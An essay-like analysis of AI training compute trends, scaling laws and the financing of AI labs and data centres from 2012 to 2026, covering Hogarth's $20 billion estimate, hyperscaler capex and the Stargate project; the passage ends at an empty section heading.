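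In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel accepted the figures and questioned what people inferred from them. OpenAI had presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. But if the progress of 2012 to 2018 had required 300,000 times more compute, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than people thought, and progress could slow once spending stopped growing so fast. Both readings assume that compute matters a great deal, but they differ on how much longer anyone can keep adding it.

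### What later data showed

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 AI systems from seven decades, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found nearly the same result for the period OpenAI had studied, so the 2018 finding described those years reasonably well, but it was a poor guide to the years that followed.

| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
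| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012 to 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at any time | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

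Sevilla and colleagues thought that OpenAI had mixed two trends. Around 2015, a few companies began to train flagship systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, and a single line through both groups is steeper than the trend in either. The 9.9-month doubling time for the largest systems is based on only 16 of them, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that it may be noise. Epoch's later growth figure of 4.2× excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister program because including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3×.

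AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward end point because a newer list by Epoch AI puts its compute at about 1/250 of Carey's figure. Most of its compute went into playing games to generate training data, and the lower figure may leave that out. Early growth was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. On the same list, a translation system that Google published in 2016 used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, a doubling every 3.5 months. From that system to GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months.

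According to the most recent figures, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in total. This is less than half the yearly growth that OpenAI found in 2018, but it has lasted longer and began when training runs already cost much more.

### Spending, chips and time

Only part of this growth came from money. The compute in a training run equals the value of the chips, times their computing speed per dollar, times the length of the run. According to Epoch, the cost of the largest runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute.

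The cost rises when a company uses more hardware or uses it for longer. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Dividing the annual growth in cost, a factor of 3.5, by 1.4 gives annual growth of about 2.5 times in the value of the hardware.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
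|---|---|---|
| More hardware, by value | 2.5× | just over half |
| Longer training | 1.4× | a fifth |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49× | a quarter |
| All three multiplied | 5.2× | |

By a rough estimate, spending accounts for three quarters of the growth. Any buyer of chips would have gotten the remaining quarter without a larger budget. The shares are based on logarithms because the three parts multiply, and they are approximate because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the other two start in 2020.

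Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into physical quantities. Each year, the number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the training time 1.53-fold. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from spending and how much from better technology, because a faster chip may cost more.

Training time will probably stop growing first. Chips and methods keep improving, so a company that starts a very long training run could often get a better model by starting later. Epoch puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027. For compute to keep growing at the same rate, the value of the hardware would then have to rise 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

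Epoch AI has also proposed a newer version of Carey's argument, based on investors' caution instead of an absolute limit on spending. Few investors will pay for several tenfold increases in compute at once when the returns are uncertain. They pay for one, see what the product earns, and then decide whether to fund the next. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year between the start of a project and its release, which slows growth in compute well before the money runs out.

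### What a training run cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The most expensive announced runs were for GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million.

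These are amortised costs, which count only the value the hardware loses during a run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a company that used $1 billion of hardware for three months would have an amortised cost of about $80 million. But someone must first buy the hardware. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortised cost of the run. A start-up therefore needs either investors who can pay for a cluster or a cloud company that already owns one.

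Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. For four models, they also counted the pay of research staff, which made up 29% to 49% of total development costs, while energy made up 2% to 6%. So a good part of the money went to researchers and engineers, whose pay can rise when companies compete for them even if nobody trains a larger model.

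Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, had said that companies would come close to that figure in 2024. The available estimates suggest he was too early. In a chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If that run dates from July 2026, costs have only doubled each year since GPT-4, which is slower growth than Cottier and colleagues estimated and slower than Epoch's newer estimate of 3.5-fold a year. But the run may well be older, which would mean faster growth, and the chart covers only models with a published cost estimate.

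### Scaling laws

To justify paying the rising cost of compute, a company needs some idea of what the next model will be like before it buys the chips. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a way to predict this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute.

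A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. Ten times the compute, if used well, cut the error by about 11%. They advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model a little over five times larger on not quite twice as much data.

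Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where

- L is the predicted error on text the model hasn't seen;
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data;
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly;
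- A and B are constants that set how much error comes from having too few parameters and too little data;
- a and b are exponents that set how quickly those two errors shrink.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed C must choose between a larger model and more data. Error is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)), or C^0.45, and D grows in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)), or C^0.55.

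With ten times the compute, the model should be 2.8 times larger and the data 3.5 times larger. The term A/N^a shrinks by a factor of 2.8^0.34 ≈ 1.42, and B/D^b by 3.5^0.28 ≈ 1.42. The reducible error, which is everything above E, therefore falls by about 30%. A developer needs about 90 times the compute to halve it.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Repeated tenfold increases in compute would change the predicted error as follows.

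| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total error | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 0.173 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 0.122 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

At constant prices, each row costs about ten times as much as the one above it and brings a smaller improvement. Scaling up therefore makes sense as an investment only if a small fall in error makes a model much more useful, and the formula does not measure usefulness.

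Chinchilla suggests that small falls in error can matter. DeepMind trained it with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used almost five times as much data. By the formula, the total error fell by only about 3%, yet the score on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics, rose from 60% to nearly 68%. The effect of a given fall in error on test scores varies from task to task, so an investor can't tell from a model's error on general text whether it will write working software, or whether customers will pay for it.

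Chinchilla's gain also cost almost no extra money. According to the formula, the better balance of model size and training data helped as much as nearly four times the compute would have. DeepMind published the method, so OpenAI and everyone else could use it. Publishing was an odd choice for a company racing to be first, although it was still normal among AI researchers in 2022.

Some of the published numbers turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in three ways, and the third, which produced the formula, disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data from the original paper's charts and found two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published results were rounded so much that predictions made from them were off. The stated margins of error were also too narrow. They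 would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

Besiroglu and colleagues' fit agrees with the other two methods. Its exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34%, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute, where the original fit implied 90. A planner who relied on the original fit would have greatly overestimated the cost of a large improvement. The main advice, to increase model size and data about equally, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original method in various ways and still confirmed that advice. It also describes attempts to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had favoured larger models. One explanation is that they left some parameters out of their count.

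### OpenAI and Anthropic look for investors

OpenAI sought large investors before any of these formulas were published. In its 2024 account of the dispute with Musk, the company says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. The new company could take investors' money and give its staff a stake, but it capped investors' returns.

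OpenAI capped the returns of its first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, with anything above that going to the non-profit. A hundredfold return is excellent for a venture fund, so the cap cost an ordinary investor very little. It mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought possible if they built AGI. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

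Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, partly out of worry about Google's lead. This was about seven and a half times the total donations to OpenAI's non-profit. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI was likely to spend much of the money on Microsoft's computing services. By May 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips.

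Microsoft invested in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so the published formulas can't have persuaded it. Microsoft could have seen "AI and Compute" and OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which came out in February 2019, and OpenAI may have shown it unpublished results. Scaling laws better explain the later investments, because they let a company justify asking for a specific sum by saying how large a model the money would pay for and roughly what error to expect.

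Anthropic is the clearest case. Amodei, Kaplan and two others who worked on the 2020 paper left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. The company raised $124 million that May in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier backed DeepMind and OpenAI. In April 2022 it raised another $580 million, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That round equals almost 40% of the $1.5 billion PitchBook counts for all AGI companies in 2022.

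Anthropic said it would use the second round to build large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computation. Its founders thought safety research had to be done on the most powerful models, and by their own scaling laws those models would be expensive. A company with this view has to raise more money whenever the largest models grow, even if it doesn't want to be first, and from the outside this would look much the same as racing.

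Many of these early backers were not typical investors either. Tallinn had worried about AI for years, and Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism, a movement that counts advanced AI among the greatest risks to humanity. Cheap capital also helped. FTX could invest so much because cryptocurrency prices had soared, but it went bankrupt in November 2022. Its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid.

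### Cotra's forecast of spending

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that developers' willingness to pay would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Carey had used the same share for a government project.

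The assumption that training costs would reach $1 billion in 2025 was bold at the time. They would have to rise almost threefold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million, faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues later measured.

Costs fell somewhat short of Cotra's forecast. If the record in July 2026 was about ten times GPT-4's $40 million, no 2025 run with a published estimate had an amortised cost much above $400 million. According to Cottier and colleagues, using rental prices for computing gives figures about twice as high, which would bring the most expensive run to around $800 million. Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of between one and three, which is a good result over five years for costs growing this fast.

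Her assumption about the years after 2025 looks less reliable. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, while Epoch's latest figure for the largest training runs is 250% a year. A single run has also become a small part of an AI company's spending. Epoch estimated that OpenAI alone had access to more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, most of which it needed for experiments and serving customers.

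## The eight organisations and their $20 billion, 2023

Hogarth did not name his eight organisations or explain how he reached $20 billion. The best clue is a note in State of AI (2022), the survey he and Nathan Benaich published six months before the essay. To compare donations for AI safety with investment in AI companies, they added up the funding of Adept, Hugging Face, Cohere, AI21, Stability, Inflection and Anthropic. Adding OpenAI would make eight, but it is only a guess that Hogarth used the same list in April 2023.

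The table below replaces Hugging Face, which mainly runs a site where developers share models, with Character.AI, a chatbot company started by former Google researchers. The 2022 rounds come from State of AI. The totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability come from AI Impacts (2023), a research group that took them from the Crunchbase database at the end of March. AI Impacts added the Adept and Character.AI rounds in July, but both companies had announced them in March. For Cohere and AI21, the table subtracts later rounds from Javaheri's September 2024 totals.

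| Organisation | Raised by mid-April 2023 | Main rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $11.0bn | Microsoft's $1bn (July 2019) and $10bn (January 2023), both partly in cloud credits |
| Anthropic | $1.3bn | $124m (May 2021), $580m (April 2022), most of the rest from Google (early 2023) |
| Adept | $0.42bn | $65m (April 2022), $350m (March 2023) |
| Inflection | $0.23bn | $225m (May 2022) |
| AI21 | at most $0.22bn | several rounds |
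| Cohere | $0.17bn | $125m (2022) |
| Character.AI | $0.15bn | $150m (March 2023) |
| Stability | $0.10bn | several rounds |
| Total | $13.6bn | |

The total of $13.6 billion is about two thirds of Hogarth's figure. Crunchbase may have missed some of Microsoft's money. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its funding commitments to OpenAI came to $13 billion, but the two rounds in the table account for only $11 billion. Press reports date the other $2 billion to the period between those rounds, which would raise the total to $15.6 billion. By July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Cohere had raised another $2.3 billion. Hogarth is a well-connected investor and may have heard about those rounds early, but even they would bring the total to just under $18 billion. If he meant only money raised since January 2023, the count in mid-April was about $11 billion.

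Microsoft supplied more than four fifths of the total, with or without the extra $2 billion. The eight organisations had raised $2.6 billion from other sources, and Anthropic had raised half of that. The median organisation had about $220 million, roughly ten times DeepMind's $23 million. The average of $2.5 billion, which implies 109-fold growth per organisation, isn't representative of any of them.

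### Microsoft's $10 billion

Microsoft announced its "multibillion-dollar" investment in OpenAI in January 2023 without giving an exact sum, according to TechSpot's *Big Tech is winning over AI startups with more than just money*. Press reports put it at $10 billion, which AI Impacts lists as the largest investment ever made in an AI company. Microsoft would reportedly receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had its money back, and then a 49% stake, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023).

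Ten months later, OpenAI had received only a fraction of the money in cash. According to Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, Microsoft was paying in instalments, and much of the investment took the form of cloud computing. His sources were anonymous and both companies declined to comment, but a later staff study from the FTC, the American competition regulator, supports his account. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) drew on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the partnerships required the AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Microsoft's 2019 deal had also included many cloud credits, according to The Information.

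Credits were nearly as good as cash for training models on Microsoft's servers, but OpenAI couldn't use them to pay salaries or rent computers elsewhere. They also cost Microsoft less than their face value, because cloud prices include a profit margin. At a hypothetical 40% margin, $5 billion of credits would cost a cloud company $3 billion to honour. So the $10 billion is a better guide to what OpenAI could train than to what Microsoft gave up.

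Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology immediately, and by November 2023 it had built it into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub. Its investment, the largest item in Hogarth's total, therefore made some commercial sense even for a company that didn't expect AGI.

### The count at the end of the year

If the count covers the whole of 2023 and includes everything that investors promised, it does reach $20 billion.

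| Organisation | Raised or promised in 2023 | Main investors or rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.3bn | Microsoft $10bn, others $0.3bn |
| Anthropic | up to $7.0bn | Amazon up to $4bn, Google $0.55bn and then up to $2bn, a further round of $0.45bn |
| Inflection | $1.3bn | Microsoft and Nvidia among others |
| Mistral | about $0.5bn | $415m of it in December |
| Adept | $0.35bn | March round |
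| Cohere | $0.27bn | June round |
| Character.AI | $0.15bn | March round |
| xAI | $0.13bn | Javaheri's total, less a later round |
| AI21 | $0.12bn | Nvidia and Google among others |
| Total | about $20.1bn | |

Some of Google's $0.55 billion may have gone into Anthropic's $0.45 billion round, in which case the table counts it twice. The close match with Hogarth's figure is probably luck. In April he couldn't have known that Amazon would invest in September, and Mistral and xAI had barely started.

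The total also includes large sums that were promised but not paid immediately. Amazon paid Anthropic $1.25 billion in 2023 and the rest in March 2024, while Google paid $500 million of its second investment up front. If the table counted only the $1.25 billion and the $500 million for those two investments, the total would be about $15.9 billion, still including all of Microsoft's $10 billion. That is close to the $16.6 billion PitchBook counts for AGI companies that year, although PitchBook's series covers 41 deals and may treat promised money differently.

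The total is larger when more kinds of AI company are counted. SiliconANGLE reports PitchBook's estimate that start-ups in generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, raised $27 billion in 2023. Thornhill, in *Demis Hassabis says AI funding is causing hype and grifting*, cites a figure of $42.5 billion, raised by AI start-ups of every kind in 2,500 funding rounds.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied two thirds of PitchBook's $27 billion. In the narrower table they account for more than 80%, and all other investors for at most $3.6 billion. That is more than twice the $1.5 billion PitchBook counts for all AGI companies in 2022, so other investors had become keener too. But most of the increase came from these three companies, which sold cloud computing and were developing their own AI models.

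Low interest rates don't explain the jump well. TechSpot attributes the record technology investment of 2021 partly to very low rates, but rates had risen sharply by 2023. AI Impacts found that funding for AI companies fell from $87 billion in 2021 to a yearly rate of $37 billion between July 2022 and March 2023, and that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than a third of the smaller sum. Investors were putting less into AI as a whole but much more into a few companies building large models. The three cloud companies could make these investments because they had large profits and could pay partly in computing.

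### What Hogarth argued from the figure

Hogarth thought the money mattered because it bought compute, and compute made models more capable. He wrote that the labs were waiting for new chips, and that models trained in 2024 would use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest models of April 2023. His figure was too high. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured, the increase by the end of 2024 would have been about 15-fold.

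Hogarth also thought venture capital investors were wrong to reward companies for building more capable systems more than for understanding them, and he had found it hard to interest other investors in alignment. A well-meaning company couldn't escape this pressure by itself. He judged that even Anthropic, which had 42% of its team working on alignment in 2021, was "locked in the same race". He said many leading developers privately admitted that they had no agreed way to slow down, and he believed they would welcome government intervention.

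He wrote that governments had until the end of 2023 to control access to the most advanced chips. In the longer run, he wanted it to be illegal to try to build AGI anywhere except in one highly secure facility, which he called the Island. No system could leave the Island for commercial use until its developers had proved it safe. He cited CERN as a precedent. Governments run this European physics laboratory together, without a profit motive. He also asked the leading labs to coordinate more closely or even merge their efforts.

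Most of this argument would hold with a smaller number. If developers can't agree to slow down, that is a problem whether they have $2.6 billion or $20 billion. The source of the money matters more for his remedy. Eight independently funded developers would be hard to restrain, but a government that wanted to slow these eight in 2023 could have achieved a lot by regulating three cloud companies.

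### The objections

The business case for AI was less clear in 2023 than it is now, and some critics doubted that the boom would last. In March, The Irish Times' *Hype about AI warrants scepticism* (2023) reported that many investors were struggling to see a business case beyond better chatbots. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic alone took in $33 billion from customers.

The complaint that firms used talk of dangerous, all-powerful AI to attract attention and capital has held up better. It came from the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of large AI companies, and the technology journalist Brian Merchant later made the case in detail. He quotes Sam Altman telling an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to pay investors back. Merchant accepts that Altman probably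 meant this, but argues that the promise of AGI took the place of a business plan. Hassabis, who has good reason to want AI funded, told the Financial Times in 2024 that the money brought hype and "maybe some grifting", according to Today in the Markets' *Huge AI funding leads to hype and ‘grifting’, warns DeepMind’s Hassabis*.

This kind of marketing can make a company such as Adept hard to classify. Air Street Capital's *State of AI newsletter June 2022* (2022) described Adept as "AGI for your computer workflows", while Fortune (2022) grouped it with Cohere and Inflection as companies building AI to assist people. Air Street, the fund of Hogarth's co-author Benaich, had invested in Adept, so it had a reason to prefer the grander description. But a company can buy chips and train a powerful model whatever it calls the result, so this objection casts more doubt on the count of AGI companies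 than on the worry about capability.

Not everyone accepted that more money would lead to AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an investor who writes as kai1527427 objected that Hogarth treated the date of AGI as the only open question, when experts disagreed about whether it was even possible. Javaheri cites a more technical objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that larger language models would not become generally intelligent because they adapt poorly to tasks unlike those they have seen. If Chollet was right, the $20 billion bought better products but little progress towards the AGI Hogarth had in mind.

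The same investor questioned Hogarth's motives. He found "God-like AI" an emotional phrase and predicted that the advocates of regulation would be among those who gained from it. The suspicion is reasonable, since strict rules can protect existing companies from newcomers, and Hogarth owned shares in one of them, Anthropic. But his proposal would have turned Anthropic and its rivals into something like CERN, which shareholders would probably not have welcomed, and he sold his shares two months later.

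### Which of them lasted

Three of the eight start-ups lost their leaders to large technology companies over five months in 2024. The table shows the payments that the press reported.

| Start-up | Deal | Payment | Money raised by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650m | $1.5bn |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330m | $0.4bn |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7bn | at least $0.15bn |

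The deals worked in much the same way. The large company hired the founders and many of the researchers, and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up could use that money to pay back its investors, and it carried on under new management with less ambitious plans. The large company got the people it wanted without an acquisition, which would have taken longer and might have prompted a merger review. Even so, Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, though it let the deal stand.

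Inflection had been one of the best-funded AI start-ups in the world. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and less than nine months later its chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, was running Microsoft's consumer AI business. Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend much of its attention on raising money for new models. Character.AI differed in that Google paid about 18 times what the company had raised in 2023. Google mainly wanted Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer while at Google.

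Inflection and Adept did roughly what Harris and Vickers' models predict for firms that fall far behind in a race. But an industry with high fixed costs can shrink to a few firms even without a race. A company has to pay for training before it has any customers, so one that attracts few may not survive even if its rivals never react to it.

More money brought in more companies at first. PitchBook counted 23 deals for AGI companies in 2022 and 41 in 2023, when Mistral and xAI joined the field. The money also raised the cost of staying near the front. By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI held 69% of all the money raised by the ten best-funded companies on PitchBook's list. Cohere survived by concentrating on software for businesses. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the eight whose models still ranked among the most capable. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that fewer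 teams usually mean less danger. But it assumes that a team's capability disappears when the team leaves the race, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the people who had that capability.

Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the contest as a test of financial endurance and says DeepMind was the only major lab not preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis and Suleyman had once tried to make DeepMind independent of Google, with a $1 billion pledge from Reid Hoffman, but gave up after three years of negotiations. Hoffman and Suleyman later founded Inflection, which raised $1.5 billion but still couldn't continue independently.

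## From venture rounds to data centres, 2024 and 2025

Hogarth measured the money behind AGI companies by their share sales, which worked reasonably well while these companies were small. In 2024 and 2025 the largest costs were chips, buildings and electricity, and other companies paid for most of them. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta built data centres mainly out of the profits of their existing businesses, so the money was not part of any funding round.

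Share sales kept growing all the same. These are the main rounds that the three largest independent developers announced:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.6bn | up to $40bn | $157bn (October 2024), $300bn (March 2025) |
| Anthropic | $4bn | $16.5bn, plus up to $15bn from Microsoft and Nvidia | $61.5bn (March 2025), $183bn (September 2025) |
| xAI | $12bn | $5bn | $24bn (May 2024), about $50bn (December 2024) |

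The total is $84 billion, or $99 billion including what Microsoft and Nvidia promised, about five times Hogarth's figure for eight organisations. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led OpenAI's $40 billion round, could have held back $10 billion of this if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

AI companies of every kind raised over $200 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about half of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on long-lived assets in the same year.

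### The capex of four companies

Charles Fitzgerald, a technology investor, has tracked this spending for a decade on his site Platformonomics. The 2024 figures below come from the site's *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and the 2023 figures are calculated from its growth rates. The 2025 figures come from the site's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

| Capex, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
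| Amazon | 53.4 | 83.9 | 134.7 |
| Microsoft | 41.3 | 75.6 | 118.0 |
| Alphabet | 32.2 | 52.5 | 91.5 |
| Meta | 28.0 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Total | 154.9 | 251.2 | 416.4 |
| Total, counting only Amazon's cloud business | 126.3 | 220.6 | 378.2 |

Capital spending rose 2.7-fold in two years. The four companies could afford it because their operations brought in $580 billion of cash in 2025, although Amazon spent nearly all of its share. They also began to borrow more. Selling new shares would have been a poor way to pay for data centres, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. New shares dilute the existing owners, and a company can sell them on good terms only when market conditions are favourable. A loan spreads the cost over the years in which the data centre earns money.

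Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's total of $359 billion for the four companies' spending in 2025, $57 billion below Fitzgerald's. Part of the gap is probably due to the treatment of finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. Microsoft alone acquired $29 billion of equipment this way in 2025. Data Centre Magazine's *Moody’s AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race* leaves out finance leases and gives a total of $211 billion for 2024, which is lower than Fitzgerald's even though it includes a fifth company, Oracle.

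To account for these differences, Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings and added cash spending to new finance leases. By this measure, capex at the four companies and Oracle grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 66% to 78%).

Spending reacts slowly to events. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their capex in 2023, and Google's spending took more than a year to speed up noticeably. A large data centre needs land, permits, chips and a grid connection, so part of any year's capex reflects decisions from a year or two earlier. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed construction and gave up leases on several gigawatts of capacity while its rivals were expanding, though it soon changed course. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

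### How much of it was for AI

None of the companies publishes how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon came closest when it told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending was on AI for its cloud business. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon was either exaggerating or using the word AI very broadly, since a cloud business with more than $100 billion in revenue also needs ordinary servers and storage. Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and YouTube.

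The last row of the capex table, which excludes Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans, gives a rough upper limit of $378 billion for AI capex in 2025. A better estimate is $252 billion, or 61% of total capex, assuming that ordinary computing stayed at its 2023 level of $126 billion and the rest of the $378 billion was for AI. This estimate leaves out the AI spending already under way in 2023 but counts the growth of ordinary computing since then as AI spending, so the two errors partly offset each other.

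IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) puts the AI share of the four companies' and Oracle's planned 2026 spending at about 75%. The same share of 2025 spending would be $312 billion. *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, which covers a wider group of companies, finds that 61% of their capex in mid-2025 went on technical infrastructure, including equipment unrelated to AI. A range of $250 billion to $310 billion for AI spending in 2025 therefore seems reasonable, but the true figure could easily lie outside it.

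Capex also excludes some AI spending. When Microsoft rents chips from a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave, it records the rent as a running cost. Meta put its $27 billion Louisiana data centre, Hyperion, into a separate company in which it owns 20%. Meta will lease the site and has promised to compensate the other investors if it doesn't renew, but most of the construction cost stays out of its accounts.

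### Stargate, announced and built

On 21 January 2025 Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House as the largest AI infrastructure project in history. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres for OpenAI in the United States, and that would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners expected five sites at first and perhaps 20 eventually, according to ITPro's *Stargate project*.

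In practice, the sites have relied on a chain of contracts more than on a single company with $500 billion to spend. A developer borrows money and puts up the building, Oracle leases it and fills it with chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. The published sums belong to different links in this chain:

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $500bn | What the partners said they intended to invest over four years |
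| $100bn | The part they said they would begin deploying immediately |
| $300bn | OpenAI's contract with Oracle, a purchase commitment |
| $38bn | Construction loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin |
| about $18bn | A loan for the site in New Mexico |

The two loan packages total $56 billion, or 11% of the announced $500 billion. This is the amount lenders agreed to provide, and the developers may not have spent all of it. It also leaves out most of the equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters. If the loans pay only for buildings, equipping them would take about $168 billion more. Spending the $500 billion evenly over four years would have meant spending about $220 billion by October 2026.

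Construction is furthest along in Abilene, Texas, at a site planned for about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. But Oracle has warned the site's developers that it may invoke force majeure, a clause that can excuse a company from payments when events outside its control cause delays. It cited problems with power supply and permits, according to the Vietnamese news report *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*. The site needs to generate up to 2.45 gigawatts of its own power, and residents objected to the gas turbines and diesel generators in the first plan.

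Lenders have been cautious as well. Banks spent more than six months trying to pass on the $38 billion of Texas and Wisconsin debt and had to sell it at a discount, because investors did not want so much debt that depended on one tenant (Kimani, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*). In April 2026 OpenAI paused a British branch of the project because of electricity prices and uncertain regulation. Four months later it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is about ten times the size of Abilene, but a lease is weak evidence of when the buildings will be finished.

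### Following the money in a circle

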